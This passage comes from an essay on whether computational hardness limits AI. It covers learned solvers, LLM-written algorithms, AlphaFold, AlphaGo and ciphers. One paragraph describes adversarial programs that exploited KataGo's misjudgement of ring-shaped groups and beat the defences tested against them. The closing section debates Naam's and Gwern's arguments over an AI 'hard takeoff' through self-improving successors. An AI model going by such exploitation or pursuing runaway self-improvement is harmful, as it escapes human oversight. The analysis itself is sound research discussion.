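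The argument about sparse networks is the most serious, and later tests went against it. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared newer AI methods with greedy and with KaMIS, a conventional program running on a single processor thread. The AI methods came close on small or sparse networks but fell further behind as networks got larger or denser. On random networks of 3,000 people with about 100 friends each, greedy found groups of 184 on average, KaMIS found 202, and four learned methods found between 171 and 194. None of the learned methods could train on networks of more than 3,000 people when allowed four days each on graphics processors, whereas KaMIS handles networks of a million.

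To see how one of the learned methods reached its answers, Wu and colleagues also put its choices in order and compared them with the greedy method's. The two behaved much alike, so training had mostly rediscovered a rule that takes one sentence to state.

After a fixed number of rounds in a graph neural network, each person's number depends only on people within that many steps. *Barriers for the performance of graph neural networks* (2023) explains that on large random networks where each person has many friends, any local method of this kind finds at most about 85% of the largest independent set. Greedy finds about half, and no known method does substantially better. Because the 85% limit is well above greedy's result, it does not explain why the neural networks lose to greedy.

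### Making choices inside a solver

A branch-and-bound solver reaches the right answer whichever variable it splits on, so if a model chooses the variable, a bad choice only slows the search. Learning to branch trains a model to predict which variable strong branching would choose, so that the solver can skip the linear programs that make strong branching slow.

Neural diving looks for good solutions instead. *FMIP* (2025) describes how a network estimates the likely value of each variable and the program fixes some of the variables at those values, say 6,000 out of 10,000. An ordinary solver then works on the remaining 4,000. The program does this several times in parallel, with different variables fixed, and keeps the best result. If even one fixed value is wrong, the true optimum may be out of reach, so diving can't prove that a solution is optimal.

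*Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) combined learned diving with learned branching. Diving reached an average gap of 1% three to ten times faster than the open-source solver SCIP, which the researchers had tuned for the comparison. Learned branching gave bounds 2 to 20 times tighter than SCIP's own rule on four sets of problems. The test instances were new but came from the same application as the training examples. SCIP was also a fairly weak baseline, far behind the best commercial solvers in Mittelmann's tests.

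Newer work on branching has kept much of this set-up. *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) tests much simpler models that run inside the solver's own code, again comparing them with SCIP, on 20 instances per setting. *Dynamic Stratified Contrastive Learning with Upstream Augmentation for MILP Branching* (2025) leaves to future work both a model that works across different types of integer program and an extension to solvers other than SCIP. General-purpose solvers succeeded because the same code works for flights and coal mines, and learned branching has not yet matched that.

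### Learned column generation

Airlines solve similar instances every month, which suits a learned method better. Li and colleagues apply one to column generation, which creates only the crew pairings or routes that could lower the cost. Each round involves two choices that people normally make with a fixed rule. The first is the order in which the search extends partial routes, such as starting with the most promising or those with the most spare time. The second is which of the routes it finds to add to the linear program. Adding too few means more rounds, and adding too many makes the linear program slow to solve.

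The model picks one of a few ordering rules and then chooses up to five of ten candidate routes. These choices can't change the optimum of the relaxation, because the program stops only when an exact search proves that no useful route remains.

The two choices affect each other, since the order determines which routes the search finds and the routes added change the prices for the next search. Li and colleagues therefore trained them together, using records of past runs. The model loses points for every partial route the search examines and gains points whenever the cost falls. Every run starts and ends at the same cost, so the total gain is fixed and only the amount of searching can change the score. In the three-flight example, the cost of the relaxation fell from 24 to 18 to 15, for gains of 6 and 3, and a run that went straight from 24 to 15 would gain the same 9. The gains give the model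 earlier feedback on its progress without changing its aim.

For crew pairing, Li and colleagues split seven monthly airline schedules into multi-day windows. They trained on windows from three months and tested on those from the other four.

| Test windows | Flights | Partial pairings examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 small | 132 to 261 | 41% fewer | 35% less |
| 51 large | 323 to 1,013 | 55% fewer | 45% less |

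A 45% cut in running time makes the program 1.8 times faster, which is a constant-factor gain. The plain version also solved every window, so the test did not show any instance becoming solvable for the first time. The saving was larger on larger windows and might grow further on a full month of up to 7,766 flights, but the largest window tested had 1,013.

The times exclude the model's running time. In the routing tests, where Li and colleagues report both, the model added 13% in the worst of the four main groups and under 2% in the rest. The times also cover only the relaxation at the start of the search. On Air France's fleets, nearly all the time went on finding pairings and solving linear programs, so this second limitation is less serious than it may seem.

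The baseline is the bigger worry. It is the researchers' own program with the learning removed, and it always uses one ordering rule and adds the five most promising columns. In one routing test with 20 to 60 customers, it finished the relaxation for only 185 of 300 instances in 15 minutes. RouteOpt, the specialised program for vehicle routing, fully solved most of its 200-customer test instances within an hour each. The instances differ and RouteOpt was given the optimal costs in advance, but such a large gap suggests that better hand-written methods would gain far more than 45%. Nobody has shown how much the learned choices would add to a program that already has those methods.

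### Unfamiliar instances

The routing tests included instances unlike the training data. Li and colleagues had trained that model only on clustered customers, with 6 to 18 customers per instance.

| Test instances | Time compared with the plain version |
|---|---|
| Clustered, 6 to 18 customers | 63% less |
| Clustered, 20 to 60 customers | 43% less |
| Other layouts, 6 to 18 customers | 77% less |
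| Other layouts, 20 to 60 customers | 39% less |
| No limit on vehicle capacity, small | 7% more |
| No limit on vehicle capacity, large | 69% less |

So the model kept most of its advantage, much more than BQ did. This is probably because it only chooses among sensible options and leaves the rest to an exact method. It did not help in every case, though. Li and colleagues ranked instances by how many pairs of customers a van could serve one after the other. In the lowest fifth, the learned version was 3% slower on average and was faster on only 7% of instances. In the highest fifth, it was 60% faster. A user could measure this property before deciding whether to use the model.

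Three other learned methods, which shrink or replace the search for routes, did well on small instances but transferred badly to larger ones. Two of them were faster than Li and colleagues' model on the small instances. Of the 300 larger instances, each of the three finished between 106 and 126, while the plain version finished 185. Li and colleagues' model finished 239, which counts as solving new instances. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, however, their model finished only one or two percentage points more of the large instances than the plain version, and all three other methods finished slightly more than it did on unfamiliar layouts.

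For crew pairing, the researchers had to train a new model with different inputs and ordering rules. They also tested it on months from the same collection as the training months, so the 35% and 45% cuts are weak evidence of how it would perform for an airline with a different network.

A learned method can also give a conventional solver a starting point. In *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning*, Racette, Quesnel and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score how well each activity suits each pilot, then used the scores to build a month's roster day by day. These rosters were too poor for an airline to use, but a conventional solver could improve them a few days at a time, using the rest of the rough roster as a guide to what came later. On two large real instances, the combined method was more than ten times faster than GENCOL, a leading column-generation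 solver, and its solutions were on average less than 1% from the optimum. The speedup comes partly from giving up GENCOL's guarantee of optimality.

### Programs that language models write

When a language model writes an optimisation method, the result is ordinary code that runs without the model. Usually, the model proposes a change to a program, and the system runs the new version on test instances and scores the results. It keeps the best programs and gives them back to the model to build on.

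Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, used this loop on online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin immediately. The textbook rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin with enough room. If an item of size 4 arrives and two bins have 5 and 6 units free, best fit chooses the first and leaves a gap of 1, which is wasted if no later item is that small. Choosing the second bin leaves a gap of 2, which a later item may fill. FunSearch changed only the rule that scores the bins and kept the rest of the program fixed. On test sets of 5,000 items, best fit used about 4% more bins than the theoretical minimum, and the new rule used about 0.7% more. This is a large improvement, but best fit is a simple baseline that takes one line to write.

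AlphaEvolve, a later Google system, can rewrite a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, using thousands of proposals and hours of parallel testing, as Yu, Liang and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025). Google applied it to assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine with spare processors but no spare memory can't take another job, so a poor assignment leaves capacity unused. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve's rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. The rule it competed with was already in production, and Google had good reason to improve it. At Google's size 0.7% is many machines, but the gain is small and constant.

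Yu and colleagues extended the loop to entire SAT solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers in the 2024 SAT competition. One Claude model planned each change and another wrote it, and a cluster of 800 computers tested the result on the 2024 formulas. A checker verified the solvers' answers and proofs. Over 70 rounds, the system discarded 11 versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the correctness checks and nine that were much slower.

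They then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition's formulas, which had not been used in development. With 5,000 seconds for each formula, the top three solved 347, 345 and 344, while the 2025 winner, written by people, solved 334 on the same computers. Beating the next year's champion using only the previous year's material is impressive, but the gain was about 4% in formulas solved. The new versions were also built on code that people had refined for decades, and agents that started without human-written rules consistently did worse.

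### Contests and benchmarks

Programming contests allow a direct comparison between AI systems and people. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds events on optimisation problems too hard to solve exactly, and ranks entrants by the quality of their solutions. In July 2025 an OpenAI system came second in the site's World Tour Finals, behind a human programmer. An agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won one of the regular contests that December.

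ALE-Bench turns 40 past AtCoder contests into a standard test. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its usual conditions as up to four hours of development and two to ten seconds for each run of the finished program. These conditions reward quickly writing a decent heuristic, so the results are a poor guide to whether an AI can improve a program like LKH, which runs for much longer and has been developed for decades.

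*HeuriGym* (2025) avoids famous problems, because a model may have memorised the standard methods. It has nine less familiar ones, including airline crew pairing. Its score combines yield, the share of instances with a valid answer, and quality, the expert's cost divided by the program's:

score = 2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield)

The standard score combines how often a program gives valid answers with how good those answers are compared with an expert's. A program that gives valid answers for 60% of instances, at a quality of 0.9, scores 0.72. Matching the expert on everything scores 1, and the best models of early 2025 scored about 0.6. The score caps quality at the expert's level, so an AI that does better than the expert scores no higher than one that matches it.

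Lv and colleagues ran a harder test in November 2026. They gave four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, two classic problems and three industrial ones from an optimisation competition. The agents could read and change any part of a solver and test it as they went. The agents improved an existing solver in one version of the task and wrote one from scratch in the other.

Starting from scratch, the agents beat the human-written algorithms they were compared with on flow-shop scheduling (choosing the order in which jobs pass through a line of machines). Their solvers remained far behind the experts' on the travelling salesman problem and two of the industrial problems. This fits the other results, in which AI-written methods gained most where human methods were least developed, as in online bin packing, where the method to beat was a one-line rule. Researchers have worked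 on the travelling salesman problem for sixty years.

The agents did better when they started from a good solver. They improved solution quality and solved more of the industrial instances, and in several fields the gains held on instances they had not seen. But on EAX, one of the strongest heuristics for the travelling salesman problem, the improvements were no larger than Lv and colleagues could get from a simple change to one of its settings. Much of SATFC's lead over standard SAT solvers in the television auction also came from automatic tuning, without a language model. A fair test of an AI-written solver would therefore give the human-written one the same computing time for tuning.

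## Protein structure and Go

Learned optimisation methods mostly beat conventional software by a few per cent or by a constant factor in speed. AI systems made much larger gains in predicting the shapes of proteins and in playing the board game Go, although theorists had proved a general form of each task hard. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, years before most specialists expected it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratories measure them. Neither system solved the general form that theorists had proved hard, and outsiders could have seen precursors to both successes.

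### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, drawn from 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but measuring its shape can take months or years, so biologists wanted to calculate the shape from the sequence. They generally assumed that a chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which makes folding an optimisation problem.

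In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find this shape by trying every possible one. By a typical estimate (Karplus, 1997), a chain of 100 amino acids has perhaps 10⁷⁰ shapes, and trying each for 10⁻¹¹ seconds would take about 10⁵² years. Unger and Moult (1993), in *Finding the Lowest Free Energy Conformation of a Protein*, cite a more cautious estimate of 10²⁷ years. Real proteins generally fold in milliseconds to seconds.

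The huge number of possible protein conformations rules out only exhaustive search. A determinant also has a huge number of terms, but it can be computed without adding them up one by one. Ngo and Marks (1991) pointed out in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* that biologists widely believed folding was intractable, but nobody had shown that a cleverer method couldn't exist.

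### What the folding proofs establish

Ngo and Marks gave a proof that converts an NP-complete number puzzle into a molecule. The puzzle is to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same total. The molecule is a chain of carbon atoms made of stiff segments connected by flexible joints. Each segment represents one number and has a length proportional to it. Both ends of the chain are fixed in place. The joints allow three directions, but the fixed ends are so far apart that only two of them are usable.

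The chain reaches its far pin without straining any bond only if the stretches pointing one way have the same total length as those pointing the other way. For the list 1, 3, 2, the stretch of length 3 can point one way and the stretches of lengths 1 and 2 the other, so a strain-free shape exists. If a list can't be split into two groups with equal sums, every shape has some strain. A fast method for finding the lowest energy of any such chain would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether a list can be split evenly.

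The construction has a weakness as a model of real molecules. A textbook method solves the puzzle quickly when the numbers are small, so the hard lists contain enormous numbers, and the length of the chain grows in proportion to the numbers. Fifty numbers of 30 digits each would need a chain of more than 10³¹ atoms.

Unger and Moult avoided this with a different model, in which each amino acid fills one cell of a three-dimensional grid. Their puzzle is to arrange n items in a row so that pairs with a high weight end up close together. Each item becomes one unit of the chain, and the 3n + 2 inert units between consecutive items leave enough slack to put the items in any order. The artificial energy is the sum of each pair's weight multiplied by its distance, plus a prohibitive penalty if the items leave the row. Ten items need a chain of only 298 units, a normal length for a protein. But the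 energy is very unlike a protein's, because it grows with distance, whereas real forces fade, and it needs a different kind of unit for every item.

Later proofs removed that objection too. The hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, which Ken Dill introduced in 1985, has two kinds of unit. H units avoid water and P units don't. The chain folds on a grid, and the best fold has the most contacts between H units that aren't neighbours in the chain. The chain H-P-P-H has no contacts when straight, but bending it into a square brings its two H ends together and makes one contact. In 1998 researchers proved that finding the best fold is NP-complete on flat and three-dimensional grids. The methods with guarantees are weak. *FoldingZero* (2018) lists one that always gets at least two fifths of the possible contacts in three dimensions, and one that gets a third on a flat grid.

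So the hardness doesn't depend on a strange energy function, but it still depends on having to handle every sequence, including those designed to encode a puzzle. Ngo and Marks correctly concluded in their abstract that, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, an efficient method has to exploit properties of proteins that rule out such constructions.

Natural proteins probably have such properties, because evolution has had to keep chains that fold reliably. Most possible chains may not have them. *Penalty-free quantum optimization applied to lattice protein folding* (2026) cites complete enumerations of HP sequences of up to 30 units, in which only about 2% had a single best fold, so the rest had no well-defined structure.

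### What AlphaFold 2 does instead

Evolution also leaves evidence about a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species tend to have nearly the same shape even when their sequences differ considerably. Suppose positions 20 and 75 of a chain touch. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 20, the protein may stop working unless a smaller one appears at position 75. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions change together, and a program that compares the sequences can infer from this, without any physics calculations, that they touch.

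AlphaFold 2, built by Google's DeepMind, first searches databases for sequences related to the protein's and lines them up in a table. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins. A neural network then keeps one table about the related sequences and another about every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly updates each from the other. The updates include a consistency check, because if position A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. The last part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates, and the program feeds the result back through the network to refine it. For a chain of 384 amino acids, one pass of the whole procedure takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

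DeepMind trained the network on the public archive of measured protein structures, which held about 170,000 by 2020. Biologists knew only hundreds when Unger and Moult wrote in 1993.

The program never searches for the chain's lowest-energy shape. A short energy calculation at the end pushes apart atoms that collide, but the developers found that it didn't improve accuracy. They changed the problem by limiting it to chains that evolution has produced and by predicting the shape that a laboratory would measure, with no guarantee of getting it right.

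AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. There is some dispute about how much physics the network has also learned. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showed in 2022 that it can often distinguish good candidate shapes from bad ones without any related sequences. They argue that it has learned something like an energy function, and that the related sequences mainly give it a starting point for its search. If so, AlphaFold 2 does a little of the energy minimisation that the hardness proofs describe, but from a starting point that makes the search easy.

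### The CASP scores

The evidence for the jump comes from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, is calculated by laying the prediction over the measured structure and averaging the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Scores of around 90 are comparable to experimental results.

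| Contest | Best team's median GDT on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 | 58.9 (first AlphaFold); the next team had 52.5 |
| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

AlphaFold 2's median score across all the proteins in 2020 was 92.4. Its typical error in placing the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

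Each contest uses a different set of proteins, so small changes in the score mean little, but a rise of 28 points in two years is large.

### The problem that AlphaFold left alone

People can still look for a provably best fold, and protfold, an integer program in MIPLIB, shows how hard that is. Its contributor, Armin Fügenschuh, worked on the HP model, and ZIB's *Protein Folding* (2011) describes the formulation, which places a string of H and P units on a grid so that as many H units as possible touch.

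MIPLIB's *protfold* instance is tiny by biological standards. It has 1,835 yes-or-no variables, which matches a chain of 35 units on a grid of 49 cells, with 35 × 49 = 1,715 variables for which unit sits where and 120 for the pairs of touching cells, if cells also touch along one diagonal. The optimum is −31, apparently 31 contacts with the sign reversed, while the relaxation gives −41.96. This 35% gap is far wider than the gap on Air France's crew schedules, and it leaves branch and bound with a great many cases to go through.

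Koch and colleagues wrongly listed protfold among the five old instances without a proof of optimality. The news section of MIPLIB's *Mixed Integer Problem Library* lists it among six instances solved in November 2006. *Solving hard MIPLIB2003 problems with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers* (Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues, 2013) names the instances still open after that, which are the other four on Koch and colleagues' list. The library's 2010 edition still classed protfold as hard.

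Here too, a good solution came well before the proof. In March 2005 MIPLIB already had one with an objective of −30, one contact short of the best. *FoldingZero*, a paper from the month the first AlphaFold won its contest, describes other methods for the HP model, including reinforcement learning, simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, as having had limited success. This mattered little to biologists, because the best fold of 35 abstract units on a grid doesn't give the shape of any real protein.

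### What remained hard after 2020

DeepMind published predicted structures for nearly all human proteins in 2021 and for more than 200 million proteins the year after. In the human set, AlphaFold predicted the positions of only 58% of the amino acids with confidence. Some of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape to predict.

Other gaps mattered more to drug developers. One predicted shape doesn't show how a protein moves between shapes, and AlphaFold 2 was poor at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's shape. It also modelled proteins without the small molecules used as drugs. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and academic groups soon built open versions. One of these, Boltz-2 (June 2025), also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In February 2026 Isomorphic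 Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, reported that its private successor to AlphaFold 3 more than doubled that model's accuracy on a test of unfamiliar combinations of proteins and small molecules.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure but does not address Levinthal's puzzle of how the chain finds that shape so quickly. *The protein folding problem* (2007), a review article, treats these as separate problems.

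### Whether the protein jump was sudden

In 2007 the same review said that structure prediction had "become quite good", with CASP's help. That was truer of proteins with a close relative whose known structure could be copied than of the hardest proteins, for which the best scores were still about 40 in 2016. Someone who watched only the scores for hard proteins would have seen little progress before 2018.

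CASP's test of how well programs could predict which pairs of amino acids touch was a better indicator. The precision of the best entry rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Most of that gain came from better use of evolutionary evidence and from deep neural networks, which several university groups were using. In 2018 the second-placed team scored 52.5, about two thirds of the way from 40 to AlphaFold's 58.9, so the field would have had a record year without AlphaFold.

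I don't think this argument explains the 2020 result. The archive of structures, the sequence databases and the idea of positions changing together had built up gradually, and all were public. But every other team had them too, and the next best still had nearly three times AlphaFold 2's error. The contact scores gave good reason to expect fast progress after 2016, but not a score of 87 in 2020.

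### Go on boards of any size

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Theorists study the game on an n-by-n board so that they can analyse how running time grows with board size. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that, under the usual rule against immediately repeating a position, deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in the worst case. This is stronger than NP-hardness and doesn't depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP. Robson showed that Go is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, and theorists have proved that some of those problems have no polynomial-time method.

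Robson's theorem implies almost nothing about the 19-by-19 game people play, and it would still hold if that game were easy. The positions in his proof are also artificial, with stones arranged so that a long series of captures and recaptures carries out a computation. In principle, a table listing the right move for each of the 19-by-19 board's roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions would give perfect play. Nobody could build that table, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, but this follows from the number of positions and not from the theorem.

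Finally, a Go program only has to play better than its opponent, not perfectly. AlphaGo, also from DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest plausible moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the first on 30 million positions from human games, then improved it through self-play. A search looked ahead through the suggested moves and combined the second network's estimates with quick simulated games. In terms of the hardness result, AlphaGo is a heuristic, with no bound on how far its moves are from the best ones.

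### Forecasts and results

| Date | Forecast or result |
|---|---|
| 1997 | The astrophysicist Piet Hut tells the New York Times that it may take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans |
| 1997 | The programmer Darren Cook bets John Tromp, a strong amateur, that a program will beat him by the end of 2010 |
| December 2010 | Tromp wins the bet, 4–0 |
| January 2012 | Tromp loses a rematch 3–1 to the program Zen |
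| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the leading program Crazy Stone, guesses that beating a top professional will take perhaps ten years |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 |

Coulom guessed about 2024, which was about eight years too late, though he had added that he didn't like making predictions. Lee had seen the games against Fan and still expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. Cook made his forecast thirteen years ahead and missed by about one year, but it was about a much weaker opponent.

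DeepMind rated the single-machine version of AlphaGo at 2,890 and the earlier program Crazy Stone at 1,929. On this scale, a lead of 961 points means winning about 99.6% of games, and AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs.

### Whether the Go jump was sudden

Forecasters arguably should have predicted this. Programs had improved quickly since 2006, when they began to choose moves by playing out many random games, and by one 2013 estimate they were gaining about a stone a year (weaker players receive extra stones at the start as a handicap). In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat a professional with a four-stone handicap. Extending that rate gives an even game in about 2017, much closer to the actual date than Coulom's guess, which assumed that progress would slow over the last few stones.

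There was also a specific warning ten months before the match with Fan. In December 2014 two groups, one including DeepMind researchers, published neural networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. The better network was right 55% of the time, and it beat a standard older program in 97% of games without looking ahead. Anyone who combined it with existing search methods could expect a large gain.

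Money and hardware explain some of the rest. Individuals or small teams wrote the earlier programs, while DeepMind's paper had 20 authors. The version that beat Fan ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, which raised its rating about 250 points above that of the single-machine version. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that forecasters should allow for such increases in effort and hardware before calling the result a surprise.

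I think this case is stronger on timing than on size. The single-machine version's rating lead can't come mostly from the number of processors, so the networks must have added as much as several years of progress at the earlier rate.

Go programs soon became far stronger than any person, but weaker opponents could still beat them by exploiting specific weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an attacking program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to make KataGo misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring, and it won most of its games against KataGo even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, then learned the method and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked program. In 2024 the researchers tested three defences, including training a program on such attacks, but newly trained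 attacking programs beat all three.

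## What the cases share, and whether hardness proofs limit AI

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without solving the version of Go that theorists had proved hard. In most of the other successes, people also solved a narrower problem than the one in the proof or settled for an imperfect answer.

| Case | Hardness result | What got past it | What "solved" means | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer-programming solvers | NP-hard | Decades of published ideas combined in one program | The best answer, or a small known gap, for most models people build | A little over 200 public test instances |
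| Airline crew scheduling | NP-hard | Creating only the trips that could lower the cost | A schedule at or very near the proven optimum | Very large networks, and repair after mass cancellations |
| Delivery routing | NP-hard | Cutting planes and local search | Routes very close to the best known | Most proofs beyond a few hundred customers |
| Logical satisfiability (SAT) | NP-complete | Learning a new clause from each contradiction | A yes or no that a simpler program can check | Ciphers, random formulas, some parity rules |
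| Card fraud | None | Models trained on past payments | Losses that banks and merchants can absorb | Scams in which the victim approves the payment |
| Learned and AI-written methods | That of the problem they work on | Models that make choices inside a solver or rewrite its code | A faster or slightly better solver for similar instances | Many larger or unfamiliar instances |
| Protein structure | NP-hard in simplified models | Evolutionary evidence and a neural network | A shape about as accurate as a laboratory's, for most proteins | Movement, and the effect of single mutations |
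| Go | Exponential time on boards of any size | Neural networks that guide a search | Beating the best people | Perfect play, and opponents trained to find weaknesses |

All eight cases are at least partial successes, and people mostly write case histories about successes. The table can therefore show how hard problems became solvable in practice, but not how often that happens.

### Five conditions

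Five conditions recur in these cases. The instances people need to solve have structure that a method can use. A quickly computed bound or check shows how good an answer is. A near-optimal answer is good enough. The goal stays the same while people work on it. Much of the theory was published before anyone built it into a successful program.

The next table leaves out learned methods because their conditions depend on the problem they are applied to. It adds two problems that have stayed hard, quadratic assignment and breaking ciphers.

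| Problem | Structure | Cheap bound or check | Near-best will do | Stable goal | Theory in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Crew scheduling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until a storm | Yes |
| Delivery routing | Yes | Yes, but weaker with several vehicles | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| SAT | Yes, in industrial formulas | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Card fraud | Partly | Weeks late | Yes | No | Yes |
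| Protein structure | Yes | Slow, by laboratory measurement | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Go | Yes | Yes, by playing games | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Quadratic assignment | Little | Weak | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking ciphers | None, by design | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Every success had at least some structure and some published theory. The two problems that stayed hard also have published theory, but little or no structure, so structure seems to matter more. But people usually infer that an instance has structure from a solver's success on it, which makes the explanation circular.

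The gap between the relaxation and the best real answer is a better measure of difficulty, because a solver can often estimate it before a long search. On Air France's crew schedules the gap was at most 0.012%, and the solver needed almost no branching despite an enormous number of legal pairings. On the vehicle routing instances that took a supercomputer, it was 0.22% to 0.29%. The protein-folding program protfold has a gap of 35%, and for years no one could prove an optimal answer, though it has only 1,835 variables. In these cases the gap tracks difficulty much better than size does, but they are three problems tackled with three different methods, so the pattern is only suggestive.

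### Problems that stayed hard

Suppose a hospital has 30 departments to place in 30 rooms. For each pair of departments, multiply the number of patients who move between them by the distance between their rooms, then add up the results. Finding the layout with the lowest total is the quadratic assignment problem.

The difficulty is computing a useful lower bound, not the number of layouts (about 2.7 × 10³²), since solvers have handled very large numbers elsewhere. The obvious integer program has a variable for each placement of a department in a room, and it penalises two placements only to the extent that their variables add up to more than 1. If fractions are allowed, a solver can put one thirtieth of every department in every room. Any two of those variables add up to one fifteenth, so the total penalty is zero, which is useless as a bound. Tighter relaxations give each compatible pair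 of placements its own variable. This hospital would need about 378,000 of them, and the solver would have to process them again at every node of the search.

In 2000 Kurt Anstreicher and three colleagues proved which layout was best for a well-known instance with 30 departments. The proof took several hundred computers about a week, or roughly seven years of work for one machine. Heuristics had already found an equally good layout. Twenty years later, a team with a supercomputer was still proving which layouts were best for instances of 30 to 42 departments.

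The travelling salesman problem is a special case of the hospital layout problem. If patients go only from department 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on back to 1, the best layout is the shortest tour of the rooms, and solvers have found provably shortest tours through 85,900 points. Both problems are NP-hard, so NP-hardness can't explain why the general layout problem is harder to solve in practice. A heuristic can give a hospital a good layout, but it is hard to prove that no other layout is better.

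Cryptographers deliberately build puzzles without structure. Suppose an eavesdropper has a message and its encrypted form, and wants the 128-bit key. Checking one key is very quick, but there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Local search doesn't help, because in a well-designed cipher changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so a key with 127 correct bits looks as wrong as a random one.

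A search therefore needs some sign that it is getting closer, as well as a quick check and a fixed goal. A SAT solver gets this sign even though a near-miss is useless to the user, because each contradiction lets it add a clause that rules out many other settings of the variables.

NP-hardness has little to do with the strength of ciphers. Much encryption has relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a problem that most theorists believe is not NP-hard and that a large enough quantum computer could solve in polynomial time. Airlines schedule their crews every month even though crew scheduling is NP-hard.

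### Three claims about limits

Arguments about whether complexity theory limits AI often mix up three claims: that no method solves every instance quickly, that no method solves the instances people want solved, and that no method does much better than people do.

| Problem | Every instance, quickly | The instances people want | Better than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | No known method | Mostly solved | Yes, by far |
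| Go | Impossible on boards of any size | Perfect play is out of reach | Yes |
| Breaking a good cipher | No known method | No | No, unless the attacker steals the key |

Hardness proofs bear directly only on the claim about every instance, as Vardi argues in *Lost in Math?*.

The table of results compiled by Brunner and colleagues includes a bound for the travelling salesman problem on a flat map. While the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stood, it ruled out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of points. For an instance with 85,900 points on a computer chip, √n is about 293, so if the hidden constant were 1, the worst map of that size would take about 2²⁹³ steps. Proving a tour optimal for the chip took 136 CPU-years, or about 2⁶² steps at a billion a second. The two figures don't conflict, since the bound concerns the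 worst map and leaves the constant open, but anyone who had used it as a forecast would have wrongly concluded that the chip problem was out of reach.

### The argument that complexity will hold AI back

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly designs ever more intelligent successors. He wrote that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing minds is probably one of them. Gwern quotes Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and rejects the argument.

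Naam's example supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with its square. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. The 70% appears to be √2 divided by 2. But on this scale a team with an intelligence of 1 has already built an AI of 2, so the same team-to-AI rule should apply to the next step. If a designer of intelligence x can build an AI of 2√x, successive generations run

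1 → 2 → 2.8 → 3.4 → 3.7 → … → 4

Each AI is more intelligent than its designer, but the gains shrink and intelligence levels off at 4. Naam is therefore right that a square law can prevent a runaway, although his figure of 70% is wrong on this reading. The ceiling depends on the assumption, which Gwern singles out, that every generation has the same computing power. If the hardware h instead doubles after each round, and a designer of intelligence x builds an AI of intelligence 2√(hx), the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8 and keeps doubling. Nobody knows the true rule, and these calculations show only that a square law doesn't settle whether a runaway would occur.

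Gwern also sets out the general argument as a chain of premises:

- Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to do are NP-hard or worse.
- Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
- The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
- Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
- Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
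- If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises, but disputes the premises.

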